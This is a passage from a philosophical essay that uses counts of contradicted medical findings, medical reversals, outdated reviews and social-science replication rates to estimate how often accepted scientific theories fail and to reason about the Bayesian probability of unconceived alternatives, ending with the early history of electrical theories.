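Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, compared each finding with later and better studies of the same question instead of asking experts. He started with 49 studies of treatments, published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that a treatment worked. He called a claim contradicted if later research found the treatment ineffective. He called an effect initially stronger if later research found at most half the original reduction in risk, or found that the benefit was short-lived or applied to fewer patients.

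For comparison, he matched each famous study with a less-cited one that had the same type of design and came from the same journal and year. Of those 49 controls, 38 made a positive claim.

| What later research found | Highly cited studies | Less-cited controls |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 7 | 2 |
| Initially stronger effect | 7 | 8 |
| Replicated | 20 | 20 |
| No adequate later test | 11 | 8 |
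| All positive claims | 45 | 38 |

Later research contradicted 16 per cent of the famous claims, and either contradicted or substantially weakened 31 per cent. Ruhmkorff leaves out the claims that nobody had retested, which raises the second figure to 41 per cent (14 of 34). The same calculation gives 33 per cent for the controls.

One of the contradicted claims came from the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 48,000 women and found 44 per cent less coronary artery disease among those taking hormones after the menopause. A large randomised trial later found that the hormones raised the risk of coronary events by 29 per cent. In another case, a trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody could nearly halve deaths from a kind of blood poisoning. A trial more than ten times as large found slightly more deaths among the treated patients, though the difference could have been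 due to chance.

### Established practices that did not work

Doctors can also use a treatment for years before anyone tests it properly. A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one. *In the Literature* (2013) cites an early count from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where 16 of the 35 articles that tested standard care in 2009 were reversals. *A decade of reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, covers ten years of the same journal. It reports 363 tests of established practices, of which 146 reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

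In a later, larger search, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with Prasad's 40 per cent, because 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not have been reversed since doctors had not yet adopted them. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, allows the same comparison.

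| Source | Reversals | Share of all the studies of medical practices | Share of tests of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 64 | 4% | 13% |

The last column comes closer to a replacement rate, but it does not apply to all medical practices. Researchers are more likely to run an expensive trial of a practice they doubt, and they do not test obviously necessary ones, such as stopping bleeding during surgery. The share of reversals among all established practices may therefore be well below 40 or even 24 per cent. The counts also leave out how long each practice had been in use, so they do not give a rate per year.

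The definition of a reversal is also broad. Herrera-Perez and colleagues can count a practice as reversed when a trial fails to show that it works, even if the trial doesn't show that it is ineffective. For example, they include a trial of annual mammograms for women in their forties. Women invited for screening had 17 per cent fewer deaths from breast cancer than the others, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. Systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, confirmed 53 per cent of the reversals. For most of the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

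### Reviews that go out of date

Systematic reviews ought to last longer than single studies, since they rest on more evidence. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, took 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 and looked for new evidence important enough to require an update. Evidence qualified if it changed whether a result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least half, revealed a harm or introduced a better treatment. The median time before such evidence appeared was 5.5 years. Seven reviews were already out of date when they were published.

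A half-life of 5.5 years means a yearly rate of 12.6 per cent, eight times the rate for conclusions about liver disease. If that rate were constant, 22 of the 100 reviews should have needed updating within two years, and 23 did. Shojania and colleagues set a much lower threshold for failure than Poynard's specialists did, so the higher rate does not mean that reviews are eight times as likely to be wrong. When the Cochrane organisation updated 177 of its own reviews, the conclusions of only 2.8 per cent changed in a major way.

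The difference between outdated and false evidence is even clearer in research on generative AI. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audits 40 records and finds that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. Most of the records tested at least one model family that developers had already superseded. A measurement of an old model can still be accurate, and it becomes misleading only when someone treats it as a measurement of what current AI can do.

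### The newest measurements

Most of the medical studies above are more than ten years old. The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication teams repeated studies from psychology, economics, education and other social sciences, using either new data or existing data that the original researchers had not used.

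*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replication teams found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 49 per cent of the papers. They found no significant effect for 40 per cent, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10 per cent. If we count claims instead of papers, the success rate is 55 per cent.

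Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the original. But the effects were usually smaller. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications, and detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about six times as many participants as detecting one of 0.25. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that the original researchers overestimated.

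The success rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. SCORE tried thirteen definitions, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 75 per cent on the most generous, which pools the old and new data, to 29 per cent on the strictest, which requires the original effect to lie within the margin of error of the new one. The claim that half of social science fails to replicate is true on the usual definition, but that definition should be given with the claim.

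Language models may be able to classify such changes on a much larger scale. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses a model to compare a paper's findings with the results of alternative analyses and identify any that change a finding. The model must quote the evidence for each change exactly and classify it as a reversal, a loss of support, a major qualification or a material change in size. Separate categories are better than a single category of overturned findings, because a claim that has lost its support may still be true. However, this method measures how much a finding depends on the choice of analysis, so it can miss findings that survive every reanalysis of the old data but would fail on new data.

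### Why the rates differ

Some of the variation is between fields. The reversal rate for established cancer treatments was about half the rate in the general medical journals, and reviews of cardiovascular medicine went out of date about three times as fast as other reviews. SCORE's success rates ranged from 42.5 per cent in one discipline to 63.1 per cent in another, but some disciplines had fewer than twenty papers, and chance could easily explain the differences.

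The measured rate of overturned findings also depends on how researchers select the findings. Highly cited claims did somewhat worse than the controls in Ioannidis's study, though again the difference could be due to chance. A difference is to be expected, because journals and readers favour striking results, which are more likely to be flukes, and because famous claims attract large follow-up trials, which expose their mistakes sooner. Those trials would make famous findings look less reliable than obscure ones even if both were equally likely to be true.

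When Ioannidis checked his randomised trials in 2004, later research had contradicted or weakened 8 of the 23 from 1990 to 1995 (35 per cent), but only 1 of the 16 from later years (6 per cent). The newer trials may have been better, but there had also been much less time to contradict them. Ruhmkorff thinks that this right-censoring probably made Ioannidis's overall rate too low.

For SCORE, by contrast, the year of publication made no significant difference, because the replication teams did not wait for mistakes to surface. A half-life of 45 years therefore depends as much on how long doctors take to notice a mistake as on how many mistakes they make. If research doubled in speed, the half-life might fall to 22 years even if the original studies were no worse. *Phantom Evidence* makes the related point that replication rates do not directly measure how long correction takes. We cannot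 turn SCORE's 49 per cent into a yearly rate by dividing by the age of the papers.

### A pessimistic induction that works

Ruhmkorff uses Ioannidis's results to build a local pessimistic induction. The induction covers only highly cited studies that use modern statistical methods and are among the first on their question.

1. Later studies conflicted with 41 per cent of the retested claims in the sample.
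2. We can therefore expect later studies to conflict with about 41 per cent of similar claims.
3. Learning that other studies conflict with a claim should make us less confident in it.
4. So we should already be less confident in claims of this kind.

This argument avoids several difficulties of the global version. Published findings are easier to count than theories, and citations give a rough measure of influence, although Ioannidis warns that some citations criticize the study they cite. Medical researchers did not change their methods drastically between 1990 and 2003, so there is less risk of attributing the errors of older, cruder methods to current research. Considering only first studies also weakens Ruhmkorff's own objection that each refuted theory leaves fewer candidates for the truth, since nobody has yet refuted an earlier answer to the same question.

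Ioannidis also found that lack of randomisation and small samples were likely causes of failure. Among the claims that had been retested, later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 from non-randomised studies (83 per cent) and 9 of the 28 from randomised trials (32 per cent). The randomised trials that failed had a median of 624 patients, compared with 2,165 for the other randomised trials. These causes are a better basis for prediction than a bare frequency, because a new study with the same weaknesses is more likely to fail for the same reasons. The difference between the two rates also suggests that the combined rate of 41 per cent is too broad to apply to either kind of study.

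Ruhmkorff also finds faults in the 41 per cent figure. If a first study finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 65 per cent and a second finds 10 per cent, the first counts as refuted under Ioannidis's rules. If the 10 per cent study comes first, it counts as confirmed. The rules also treat a fall from 5 to 2.4 per cent like a fall from 50 to 24 per cent, although the first two results are much closer together. Ruhmkorff expects the main lesson to hold under a better measure, but the exact figure might change.

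The argument may undermine itself, because Ioannidis warns against small, non-randomised studies, and his own study was non-randomised and looked at only 45 positive claims. Ruhmkorff replies that many of the studies Ioannidis criticises searched large numbers of variables for something significant, whereas Ioannidis examined only a few. Even if his study were of the same kind, the conflicting results would show that something was wrong with the methods of that period. The global pessimist cannot draw the same conclusion about current science, because the false theories may be concentrated in earlier centuries.

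### Findings and theories

We can learn little about the catch-all hypothesis from even a sound induction about medical findings. For example, if the question is whether vitamin E prevents heart disease, the vitamin must either lower the risk, raise it or make no difference. These options cover every possibility, so the catch-all hypothesis for that question has a probability of zero, however often doctors get the answer wrong.

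When a trial overturns such a claim, the answer that replaces it was already a known possibility. In five of Ioannidis's seven contradicted cases, the treatment turned out to have no benefit, and in the other two, both about hormones, it did harm. About four-fifths of SCORE's failures were null results, and most of the others were effects in the opposite direction. Medical reversals fit the pattern by definition, because the practice found to be just as good is an earlier or lesser one that doctors already know about.

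Conclusions of "no effect" also last longer than claims of an effect. In the original liver study, 68 per cent of the negative conclusions from randomised trials survived for 50 years, compared with 14 per cent of the positive ones. Poynard and colleagues explain this by supposing that most published claims of an effect are false, which would make most denials true. If so, scientists had usually thought of the right answer, that there was no effect, and wrongly rejected it.

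Suppose that later work overturns 40 of 100 accepted claims, and that in 38 of those cases the better answer had already been proposed. The failure rate is 40 per cent, but the right answer was missing in only 2 per cent of cases. Using 0.4 as the catch-all probability would make it twenty times too large. None of the studies here identifies the failures in which the right answer was missing, and the four categories in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* do not separate them out either.

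In the medical counts, the closest match to an unconceived alternative is a new treatment that beats the old one. *A decade of reversal* includes 756 articles of this kind, five times the number of reversals. Some of the new treatments may not have occurred to anyone when doctors adopted the old ones. But finding a better drug does not show that the old one did not work.

A reversal can still be evidence that a theory is missing something. One of the hormone trials in Ioannidis's sample had found that the treatment improved women's levels of blood fats and of a clotting protein, so its investigators expected fewer heart attacks. Later research did not dispute the blood tests, but the larger trial found more coronary disease. Anyone could have listed "the hormones do harm" as a possible answer in advance, but not every mechanism that might explain why they do harm despite the better blood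 tests. Similarly, after two common antidepressants did no better than a placebo in patients with Alzheimer's disease, Herrera-Perez and colleagues suggested that depression may work differently in those patients. A Bayesian could reasonably give the catch-all hypothesis no probability when asking whether a drug works, but a good deal when asking why it does or doesn't.

Findings can also outlive the theories that explained them. Glass still reflects about 4 per cent of the light that strikes it head-on, although physicists have given up the ether that Fresnel used to explain this. The failure rate for findings is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the failure rate for theories. To measure the failure rate for theories, Ruhmkorff suggests surveying historians of each field about which theories scientists accepted, for how long, and when they recognised that a theory had failed.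 He would include theories that have not failed so far, using standard methods for right-censored data.

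## From a replacement rate to a catch-all probability

The survey that Ruhmkorff suggests would show how often accepted theories fail, but a catch-all probability depends on how often the right theory had not been proposed. Estimating the second rate from the first requires several assumptions. Some philosophers also deny that any past rate applies to present theories.

### False theories and missing theories

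At most one of a set of competing theories can be true. If the accepted theory is false, then either one of its known rivals is true or nobody has proposed the right theory yet. So

P(catch-all) = P(accepted theory is false) − P(a known rival is true)

If there is a 30 per cent chance that the accepted theory is false and a 10 per cent chance that a known rival is true, the catch-all probability is 20 per cent.

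Historians can look up what replaced each failed theory and when someone first proposed the replacement. Let f be the share of accepted theories that failed, and u the share of those failures in which nobody had yet proposed the replacement. The catch-all probability, the chance that the right theory has not been proposed, is then roughly f × u.

This shortcut assumes that every replacement was correct, so it gives too low a figure when the replacement failed too. In 1800 most physicists thought that light consisted of particles. The wave theory that replaced this view was already more than a century old, so the shortcut counts this as a case where a known rival was right. But physicists later gave up waves in an ether too, so by a strict standard no one had proposed the right theory of light by 1800.

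The value of u also depends on how detailed a proposal has to be. Early modern philosophers said that heat is the motion of a body's parts, but Stanford does not accept this slogan as an early proposal of the kinetic theory of heat. Ruhmkorff gives the example that humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all. One of these must be true, so if they count as theories, the catch-all hypothesis is certainly false. But they are too general to compare scientifically. Researchers now argue about how much modern humans interbred with archaic populations in each region, and the right theory of that may well not have been proposed yet.

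### Why past scientists were wrong

Stanford thinks past scientists made mistakes because they failed to think of serious alternatives. He expects today's scientists to fail in the same way because they have the same mental limits.

Frost-Arnold instead argues, in *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist*, that the evidence available to past scientists was often misleading. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads twenty times in a row has good evidence for the false conclusion that it is biased. Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun in the third century BC, some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Ptolemy knew of the idea that the earth moves and rejected it. If the earth moved, the stars should have seemed to shift position over the year, but nobody could see them do so. The shift was too small for astronomers to detect until 1838.

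Better instruments do not always help. In the eighteenth century John Needham boiled gravy in sealed containers and still saw what looked like living creatures in it, which he took as proof that life can arise from lifeless matter. His opponent Lazzaro Spallanzani saw none and blamed Needham's seals. But Needham had the better microscope, which was powerful enough to show bacteria jittering in the fluid, and the jittering made them look alive.

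In these cases someone had already thought of the right answer. Frost-Arnold argues that even when nobody had, misleading evidence was often the main problem. If a physicist had proposed quantum mechanics in 1800, colleagues would have rejected it as a complication that no observation supported, so their failure to think of it does not explain why they kept classical mechanics. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, makes a similar point about special relativity, which physicists in 1785 could reasonably have dismissed as a sceptical fantasy.

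This is a good objection to Stanford's explanation, but the catch-all hypothesis concerns only whether anyone had proposed the right theory, and in 1800 nobody had.

| Accepted theory | Had anyone proposed the replacement? | Did the replacement fit the evidence as well? | Does the case add to the catch-all rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth at rest, in Ptolemy's time | Yes, Aristarchus | No | No |
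| Water as HO, in the 1820s | Yes, Avogadro | No | No |
| Classical mechanics, in 1800 | No | No | Yes |
| Newtonian gravity, in 1910 | No | Roughly | Yes |

The verdicts in the third column are Frost-Arnold's, apart from small differences in dates. Only the last row involves an unconceived alternative in the strict sense, a theory that no one had yet proposed but that fitted the evidence about as well as the accepted one. A historian who counted only such cases would underestimate how often the right theory had not been proposed.

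The value of u also depends on the date of the count. Dalton gave the formula of water as HO, and Avogadro proposed H₂O a few years later, but chemists took half a century to agree. Only in the first few years of HO's use had the right formula not yet been proposed. Counting when the old theory was accepted therefore gives a higher value of u than counting just before it was replaced. The historian should count at a stage comparable to the one today's theory has reached.

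### Working out the figures

Suppose that k theories out of a sample of n have failed. Laplace's rule, an old formula for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones, puts the probability that another theory will fail at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if we thought every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before looking at the record. It amounts to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary survivor to the sample, which keeps a short record from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

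Mizrahi found six abandoned theories in a random sample of 40, so the rule gives 7/42, or about 17 per cent. If, for illustration, nobody had yet proposed the replacement in 80 per cent of failures, the catch-all probability is 0.8 × 7/42, or about 13 per cent. Nobody has measured the actual share. If we start instead from Laudan's guess that six successful theories in seven were failures, the probability is 0.8 × 6/7, or about 69 per cent.

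| Share of replacements that nobody had proposed | Catch-all probability from Mizrahi's sample | Catch-all probability from Laudan's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 80% (assumed above) | 13% | 69% |
| 50% | 8% | 43% |
| 20% | 3% | 17% |

The two unknowns matter about equally. Accepting Laudan's guess but assuming that scientists had usually heard of the right theory gives 17 per cent, and so does accepting Mizrahi's sample and assuming that they had never heard of it.

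These figures assume that every theory has the same chance of failing. Suppose that the 40 theories came from four fields, with ten theories each, and that five of the six failures were in one field and the sixth was in another. If each field has its own failure rate, we should apply Laplace's rule to each separately.

| Record | Chance that the next theory fails | Catch-all probability | 95% range |
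|---|---|---|---|
| All fields together, 6 of 40 failed | 17% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| Either quiet field, 0 of 10 failed | 8% | 7% | 0.2% to 23% |
| Third field, 1 of 10 failed | 17% | 13% | 2% to 33% |
| Restless field, 5 of 10 failed | 50% | 40% | 19% to 61% |

The last column shows the uncertainty in each figure that comes from the small number of theories, treating the 80 per cent as exact. With a separate rate for each field, the estimates run from 7 to 40 per cent, and their uncertainty ranges extend from almost nothing to more than half. A statistician would usually move each field's rate part of the way towards the average, and less far if the fields clearly differed. This brings the estimates closer together but does not return them to the single figure of 13 per cent. Someone working in a fifth field with no record of its own would have to allow for the possibility that it resembles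 any of the other four.

Magnus expects real cases to be at least this varied. He doubts that the episodes in which scientists missed the right theory form one homogeneous reference class, because the reasons for relying on elimination and the obstacles to completing it differ from field to field. He thinks Stanford's argument has the advantage of generalising over scientists, who are easier to count than theories. But the chemists who accepted phlogiston all made the same mistake, so counting each of them separately would make the sample look much larger than it is.

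### Counting the evidence twice

A historical failure rate covers only theories that had already passed the tests needed for acceptance. A Bayesian who starts from 13 per cent and then updates on the tests that led to the present theory's acceptance therefore counts those tests twice.

The error can be large. In Sturrock's scheme, each correct prediction halves the odds of the catch-all hypothesis, so five would reduce its probability from 13 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if the theories in the sample had typically passed five such tests too, the probability should stay at 13 per cent. If the present theory had passed seven, only the extra two should count, reducing the probability to about 4 per cent. Even that may be too low, because an unconceived alternative could predict the same two results.

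Tests that come after a theory is accepted are new evidence, provided the historian counted every failure from acceptance onward. If the historian counted only failures of theories that had already lasted fifty years, the rate already reflects fifty years of success.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes first-order evidence, which concerns a particular theory, from second-order evidence, which comes from the record of science and the reliability of its methods. It recommends balancing the two. The rule against double counting makes this advice more precise. The record supplies the starting figure, and first-order evidence should change it only where the present theory is better or worse supported than the past theories were.

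### Is the projection justified?

Some philosophers object to the starting figure itself. Norton holds a material theory of induction, on which a generalisation is reasonable only if some fact about its subject supports it. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element share their physical properties. The same reasoning fails for wax, since different waxes melt at different temperatures.

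In *Historical Inductions Meet the Material Theory* (2019), the philosopher Elay Shech looks for a similar fact that would let us generalise from past theories to present ones, and finds none. Brett Park's handout on the paper (2021) summarises the candidates. A shared scientific method cannot be that fact, because the phrase covers very different ways of constructing theories, and scientists are also too varied. A third possibility is that something other than truth explains why theories succeed, but realists deny this, and establishing it would take another induction of the disputed kind.

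Shech also argues that even if past and present scientists share the mental limits Stanford appeals to, those limits do not guarantee that there are any alternatives to overlook. Brett Park finds this the weakest part of the paper and asks why facts about which alternatives are possible could not support an induction. Park's objection seems right, because if we knew that a question had many plausible answers and that scientists rarely think of more than a few, we would have good reason to expect that they had missed some.

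For a Bayesian, Shech's objection challenges the assumption that the present theory is interchangeable with those in the sample, so that we have no more reason to expect one to fail than another. Laplace's rule depends on this assumption, but someone who knows that the theories differ in age, subject and support would not accept it. The objection applies equally to optimists, because if no fact justifies projecting a 15 per cent failure rate, none justifies projecting an 85 per cent survival rate. It therefore leaves us with no figure for the probability of the catch-all hypothesis, and does not show that the probability is low.

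Shech allows for local inductions like the one about medical studies, where shared flaws support the induction as chemical uniformity does for bismuth. A replacement rate for a single field would therefore be easier to justify if we also knew why the field's theories had failed and could check whether the cause was still present.

Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, prefers to judge each science separately on its evidence. He accepts that strong evidence can mislead, as it did in classical physics, but thinks believing nothing would be a much greater error than being wrong occasionally. He compares the scientist to a 20-year-old, who can expect to live about 20,319 more days. The 20-year-old can conclude every morning that they will survive the day, and will be wrong only once. The comparison makes fallibility seem harmless, but the number of days comes from a table of past deaths, and nobody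 has a similar table for theories. From Norton's approach we can therefore conclude that the catch-all probability is above zero and can be very small, but not how small it is.

### Ignoring present evidence

Stathis Psillos makes a different objection, that the pessimistic induction reaches a conclusion about present theories without considering the evidence for them. Norton thinks this may be the most serious objection. In *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, he asks whether an astronomer should doubt that the planets go round the sun because Ptolemy thought otherwise. Psillos adds that if the historical record alone fixed a theory's probability, scientists would have no reason to look for evidence.

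Seungbae Park illustrates the problem in *Refutations of the Two Pessimistic Inductions* with three successive theories of disease. Physicians blamed disease first on an imbalance of bodily fluids, then on bad air and finally on germs. Under Laplace's rule, the first theory had a one in two chance of being false when physicians accepted it. The chance rises to two in three for the second theory, after one failure, and to three in four for the germ theory, after two failures, even though the germ theory is the best supported of the three.

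The figures don't contradict each other, because each reflects only what people could have learned from the failures up to that time. But it would be absurd to stop at these figures, because physicians can see bacteria, grow them and kill them with antibiotics, and the fluid theory never had support like that. The complaint is therefore fair against anyone who treats a historical rate as a final answer, but much less damaging to someone who uses it as a starting figure.

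A pessimist can also reply that earlier scientists had fresh and impressive evidence too, as they did for Newton's mechanics in 1900. We can lower the starting figure only if we know that the present evidence is stronger than the evidence was for comparable theories that failed.

Seungbae Park also argues that pessimism fails whether the number of unconceived alternatives is finite or infinite. If it is finite, each refutation leaves fewer, so later theories should be more probable. If it is infinite, Park says, every theory has a probability of zero, so pessimists cannot claim that later theories are less probable than earlier ones. This second half is mistaken, because infinitely many theories can have probabilities of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, which add up to one. They all have zero probability only if we treat them as equally probable.

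### Does the argument undermine itself?

Norton shares Ruhmkorff's worry that the pessimistic induction undermines itself: "The extent to which it succeeds is the extent to which it fails." If we cannot trust inductive reasoning in our best science, he argues, we can hardly trust it in the history of science, where the evidence is weaker.

Stating the argument as a *reductio* avoids the charge but doesn't give a replacement rate. A better answer is to limit which theories the argument doubts. Magnus reads Stanford as doubting only theories that scientists reached by eliminating rivals without good reason to think they had considered every serious one. We can find out which theories in an old textbook have since failed without eliminating rivals in this way, so doubting theories of matter need not mean doubting the count of failed theories.

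The strength of the charge also depends on the size of the rate. Suppose the method behind the count is as unreliable as the theories it covers. If 86 per cent of conclusions reached by scientific methods are false, we should not believe the 86 per cent figure. If only 17 per cent are false, the count has an 83 per cent chance of being sound, and we can still use it with some caution. The charge is therefore strongest against sweeping pessimism and weak against the moderate rates in Mizrahi's samples.

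### From success so far to truth

A projected replacement rate, even if justified, does not cover every way a theory can be false. Fahrbach divides the realist's inference from success to truth into three steps.

1. The theory has succeeded so far, so it will succeed in every test that scientists ever make.
2. It will succeed in every test that scientists ever make, so all its observable consequences are true, including those that nobody will check.
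3. All its observable consequences are true, so the theory is true.

The record of replacements is evidence about the first step only. Fahrbach's optimistic induction also supports only this step, since its conclusion is that our best theories will agree with whatever future observations scientists compare them with. Suppose the first step has a probability of 83 per cent, and the other two have, for illustration, 95 and 90 per cent. The probability that the theory is true is then 0.83 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 71 per cent. Allowing for the other two steps raises the probability that it is false from 17 to 29 per cent, an increase that no survey of replaced theories could reveal.

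Only part of that increase belongs to the catch-all hypothesis. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions, so the third step may fail because a known interpretation is the true one. A Bayesian can avoid the third step by treating theories with identical predictions as one theory, but the catch-all hypothesis then concerns only whether anyone has proposed a theory with the right predictions.

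### When nobody finds an alternative

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) take that approach in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They ask whether scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory is evidence for it. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles get their mass. From the 1980s they expected to find evidence of it because they knew of no other explanation that fitted the data, though they had little confidence in any particular version.

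Dawid and colleagues prove that failing to find an alternative to a theory raises the theory's probability, at least a little. Scientists are more likely to find no alternatives if few are possible, so finding none is evidence that there are few. If there are few, the theory that scientists did find is more likely to be the one that agrees with all observations. The proof assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives, and that the search affects the theory's probability only by providing evidence about that number. It holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

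A failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability more when scientists are good at finding them. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several. It has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing with all observations in the first case and a 20 per cent chance in the second, so 55 per cent overall. If scientists would overlook several alternatives 30 per cent of the time, a failed search raises the overall chance to 74 per cent. If they would overlook them 90 per cent of the time, it rises only to 57 per cent.

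Stanford's cases suggest that the second assumption may be closer to the truth in fundamental science. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that an unsuccessful search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for current science, and that it may support this explanation more strongly than the theory.

They propose using a track record to decide how many alternatives to expect. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, because otherwise scientists would have been lucky to pick the right ones so often. We could then start with the same expectation for a new theory in the programme. They describe this local induction from past successes as informal and only a partial justification. As with a failure rate, the earlier theories must resemble the new one in a way that matters, and the sample must include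 those that failed. Few theories in a programme like string theory have faced decisive tests.

### A range of permissible values

The record does not fix a single figure, so a Bayesian might want a rule for choosing one. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff doubts that such a rule exists, and compares scientists waiting for better evidence to masons who will not live to see their cathedral finished. The better evidence would be a long period of stability during which people tried hard to find alternatives and failed.

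Evidentialists hold that we should never believe more than our present evidence supports, and therefore that scientists who can't rule out unconceived alternatives should not be confident in their theories. Ruhmkorff tentatively defends voluntarism, which permits a range of values for the catch-all probability, from fairly low to fairly high. A voluntarist can still forbid values of 0 and 1, or require a vague range instead of an exact number. Evidence from a particular field may also oblige scientists to think that no existing theory is true.

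Ruhmkorff's reasons are partly practical. Some scientists would work less hard on a theory they expected to be false, and continuing to disbelieve a theory while using it every day would take effort better spent on research. Others will choose to doubt it anyway and look for alternatives. Ruhmkorff recognises the objection that the benefits of a belief are not evidence for it, and leaves the matter open.

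The objection seems strong for anyone who wants a calibrated probability. A scientist can spend a career on a theory with a 60 per cent chance of being right without pretending that the chance is 95 per cent. But voluntarism does fit the wide ranges in the table of fields, where the data allow reasonable people to differ. In the quiet fields, catch-all probabilities of 1 per cent and 20 per cent would both be defensible. In the restless field, where five of ten theories had failed, someone who chose 1 per cent would need strong evidence that the latest theory was unlike the others.

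## Theory replacement in young sciences

A researcher in a new field has no record of replaced theories to count and must use one from older sciences. The early history of those sciences is the obvious choice, because a field's first theories rest on little evidence and so might fail sooner than later ones. Very little quantitative work has tested whether they do. Chu and Evans found that the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly in larger fields, which fits the idea, but they measured field size rather than age, and turnover in citations rather than in theories. The alternative is to count theories in a few young sciences that historians have studied closely.

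### Before a field agrees

The standard account of young sciences is Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In his view, a field matures when its members come to share a basic theory, methods and standard examples, which he calls a paradigm. Before that, in the preparadigmatic stage, rival schools each explain the phenomena that suit them and handle the rest with ad hoc additions or leave it for later, and every author starts again from the foundations. Nobody knows which facts matter, so people collect whatever is at hand. Francis Bacon's seventeenth-century survey of heat, for example, includes the warmth of dung heaps. Early surveys of electricity hardly ever mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, although repulsion later proved as important as attraction. This stage usually ends when one school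 achieves something impressive enough to attract most of the next generation of researchers.

If Kuhn is right, a preparadigmatic field has no replacement rate, because it has no accepted theory to replace. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, people who studied light never agreed on a theory. Their successors agreed that light was made of particles, then that it was waves, and then that it was photons. A strict count therefore gives two replacements in the two centuries or so after optics matured and none in the two thousand years before, when the theories were much worse.

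Kuhn's dates also make it harder to attribute a field's failed theories to its youth. He thinks chemistry got its first paradigm around the time of Boyle and Boerhaave, and the study of heat got its first with Joseph Black. Phlogiston and caloric both flourished after that, so two of the best-known failures on Laudan's list belong to sciences that Kuhn considers mature.

Many sciences do not fit this pattern. Kuhn exempts mathematics and astronomy, whose first paradigms date from prehistory, and fields such as biochemistry that grew out of mature specialities. He leaves open whether parts of social science have ever had a paradigm. Sanbonmatsu and Sanbonmatsu (2017), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, question the assumption that one predominant paradigm drives the research in a field, and if they are right, the presence of rival schools does not indicate that a field is young.

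### Electricity from Gray to Franklin

In 1729 Stephen Gray discovered that electricity could travel, and he sent it along more than 650 feet of line hung from silk cords. Kuhn uses the following decades as his main example of a field without a paradigm. Some experimenters thought attraction was basic and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third group started from Gray's discovery and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors.

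In 1733 Charles Dufay found that bits of metal electrified by a glass tube repelled each other, but that a rubbed rod of resin attracted them. He concluded that there were two electricities, each of which repels its own kind and attracts the other. Dufay had no mechanism to explain this and hoped that somebody would eventually find one, according to Heilbron's *Dufay (Du Fay), Charles-François Decisternai*.

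In 1745 Jean-Antoine Nollet proposed that a charged body sends out jets of electrical matter, that its surroundings send back a return flow, and that light objects move with whichever current is stronger where they are. Gauvin writes in *Sparks and Lightning* that no earlier electrical theory had been so widely accepted. But soon afterwards experimenters invented the Leyden jar, a glass flask that stores electricity and gives a violent shock. Nollet thought that the two currents always roughly balance and that a body can never run out of electrical matter, so he could not explain why the jar's electricity disappears when it discharges. In 1747 Benjamin Franklin explained this by proposing a single fluid, with too much of it inside the charged jar and too little outside, so that a discharge restores the balance.

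Franklin's theory spread quickly after 1752, when French experimenters drew sparks from storm clouds as he had suggested. Heilbron, in *Nollet, Jean-Antoine*, points out that these experiments were irrelevant to the points on which Franklin and Nollet disagreed. He adds that the naturalist Buffon promoted Franklin's book to embarrass Nollet, whose mentor was Buffon's enemy. Nollet kept the Paris Academy confused about the matter until he died in 1770. Counting from 1745, his theory lasted seven years if it ended with the 1752 experiments, or twenty-five if it ended with his death.

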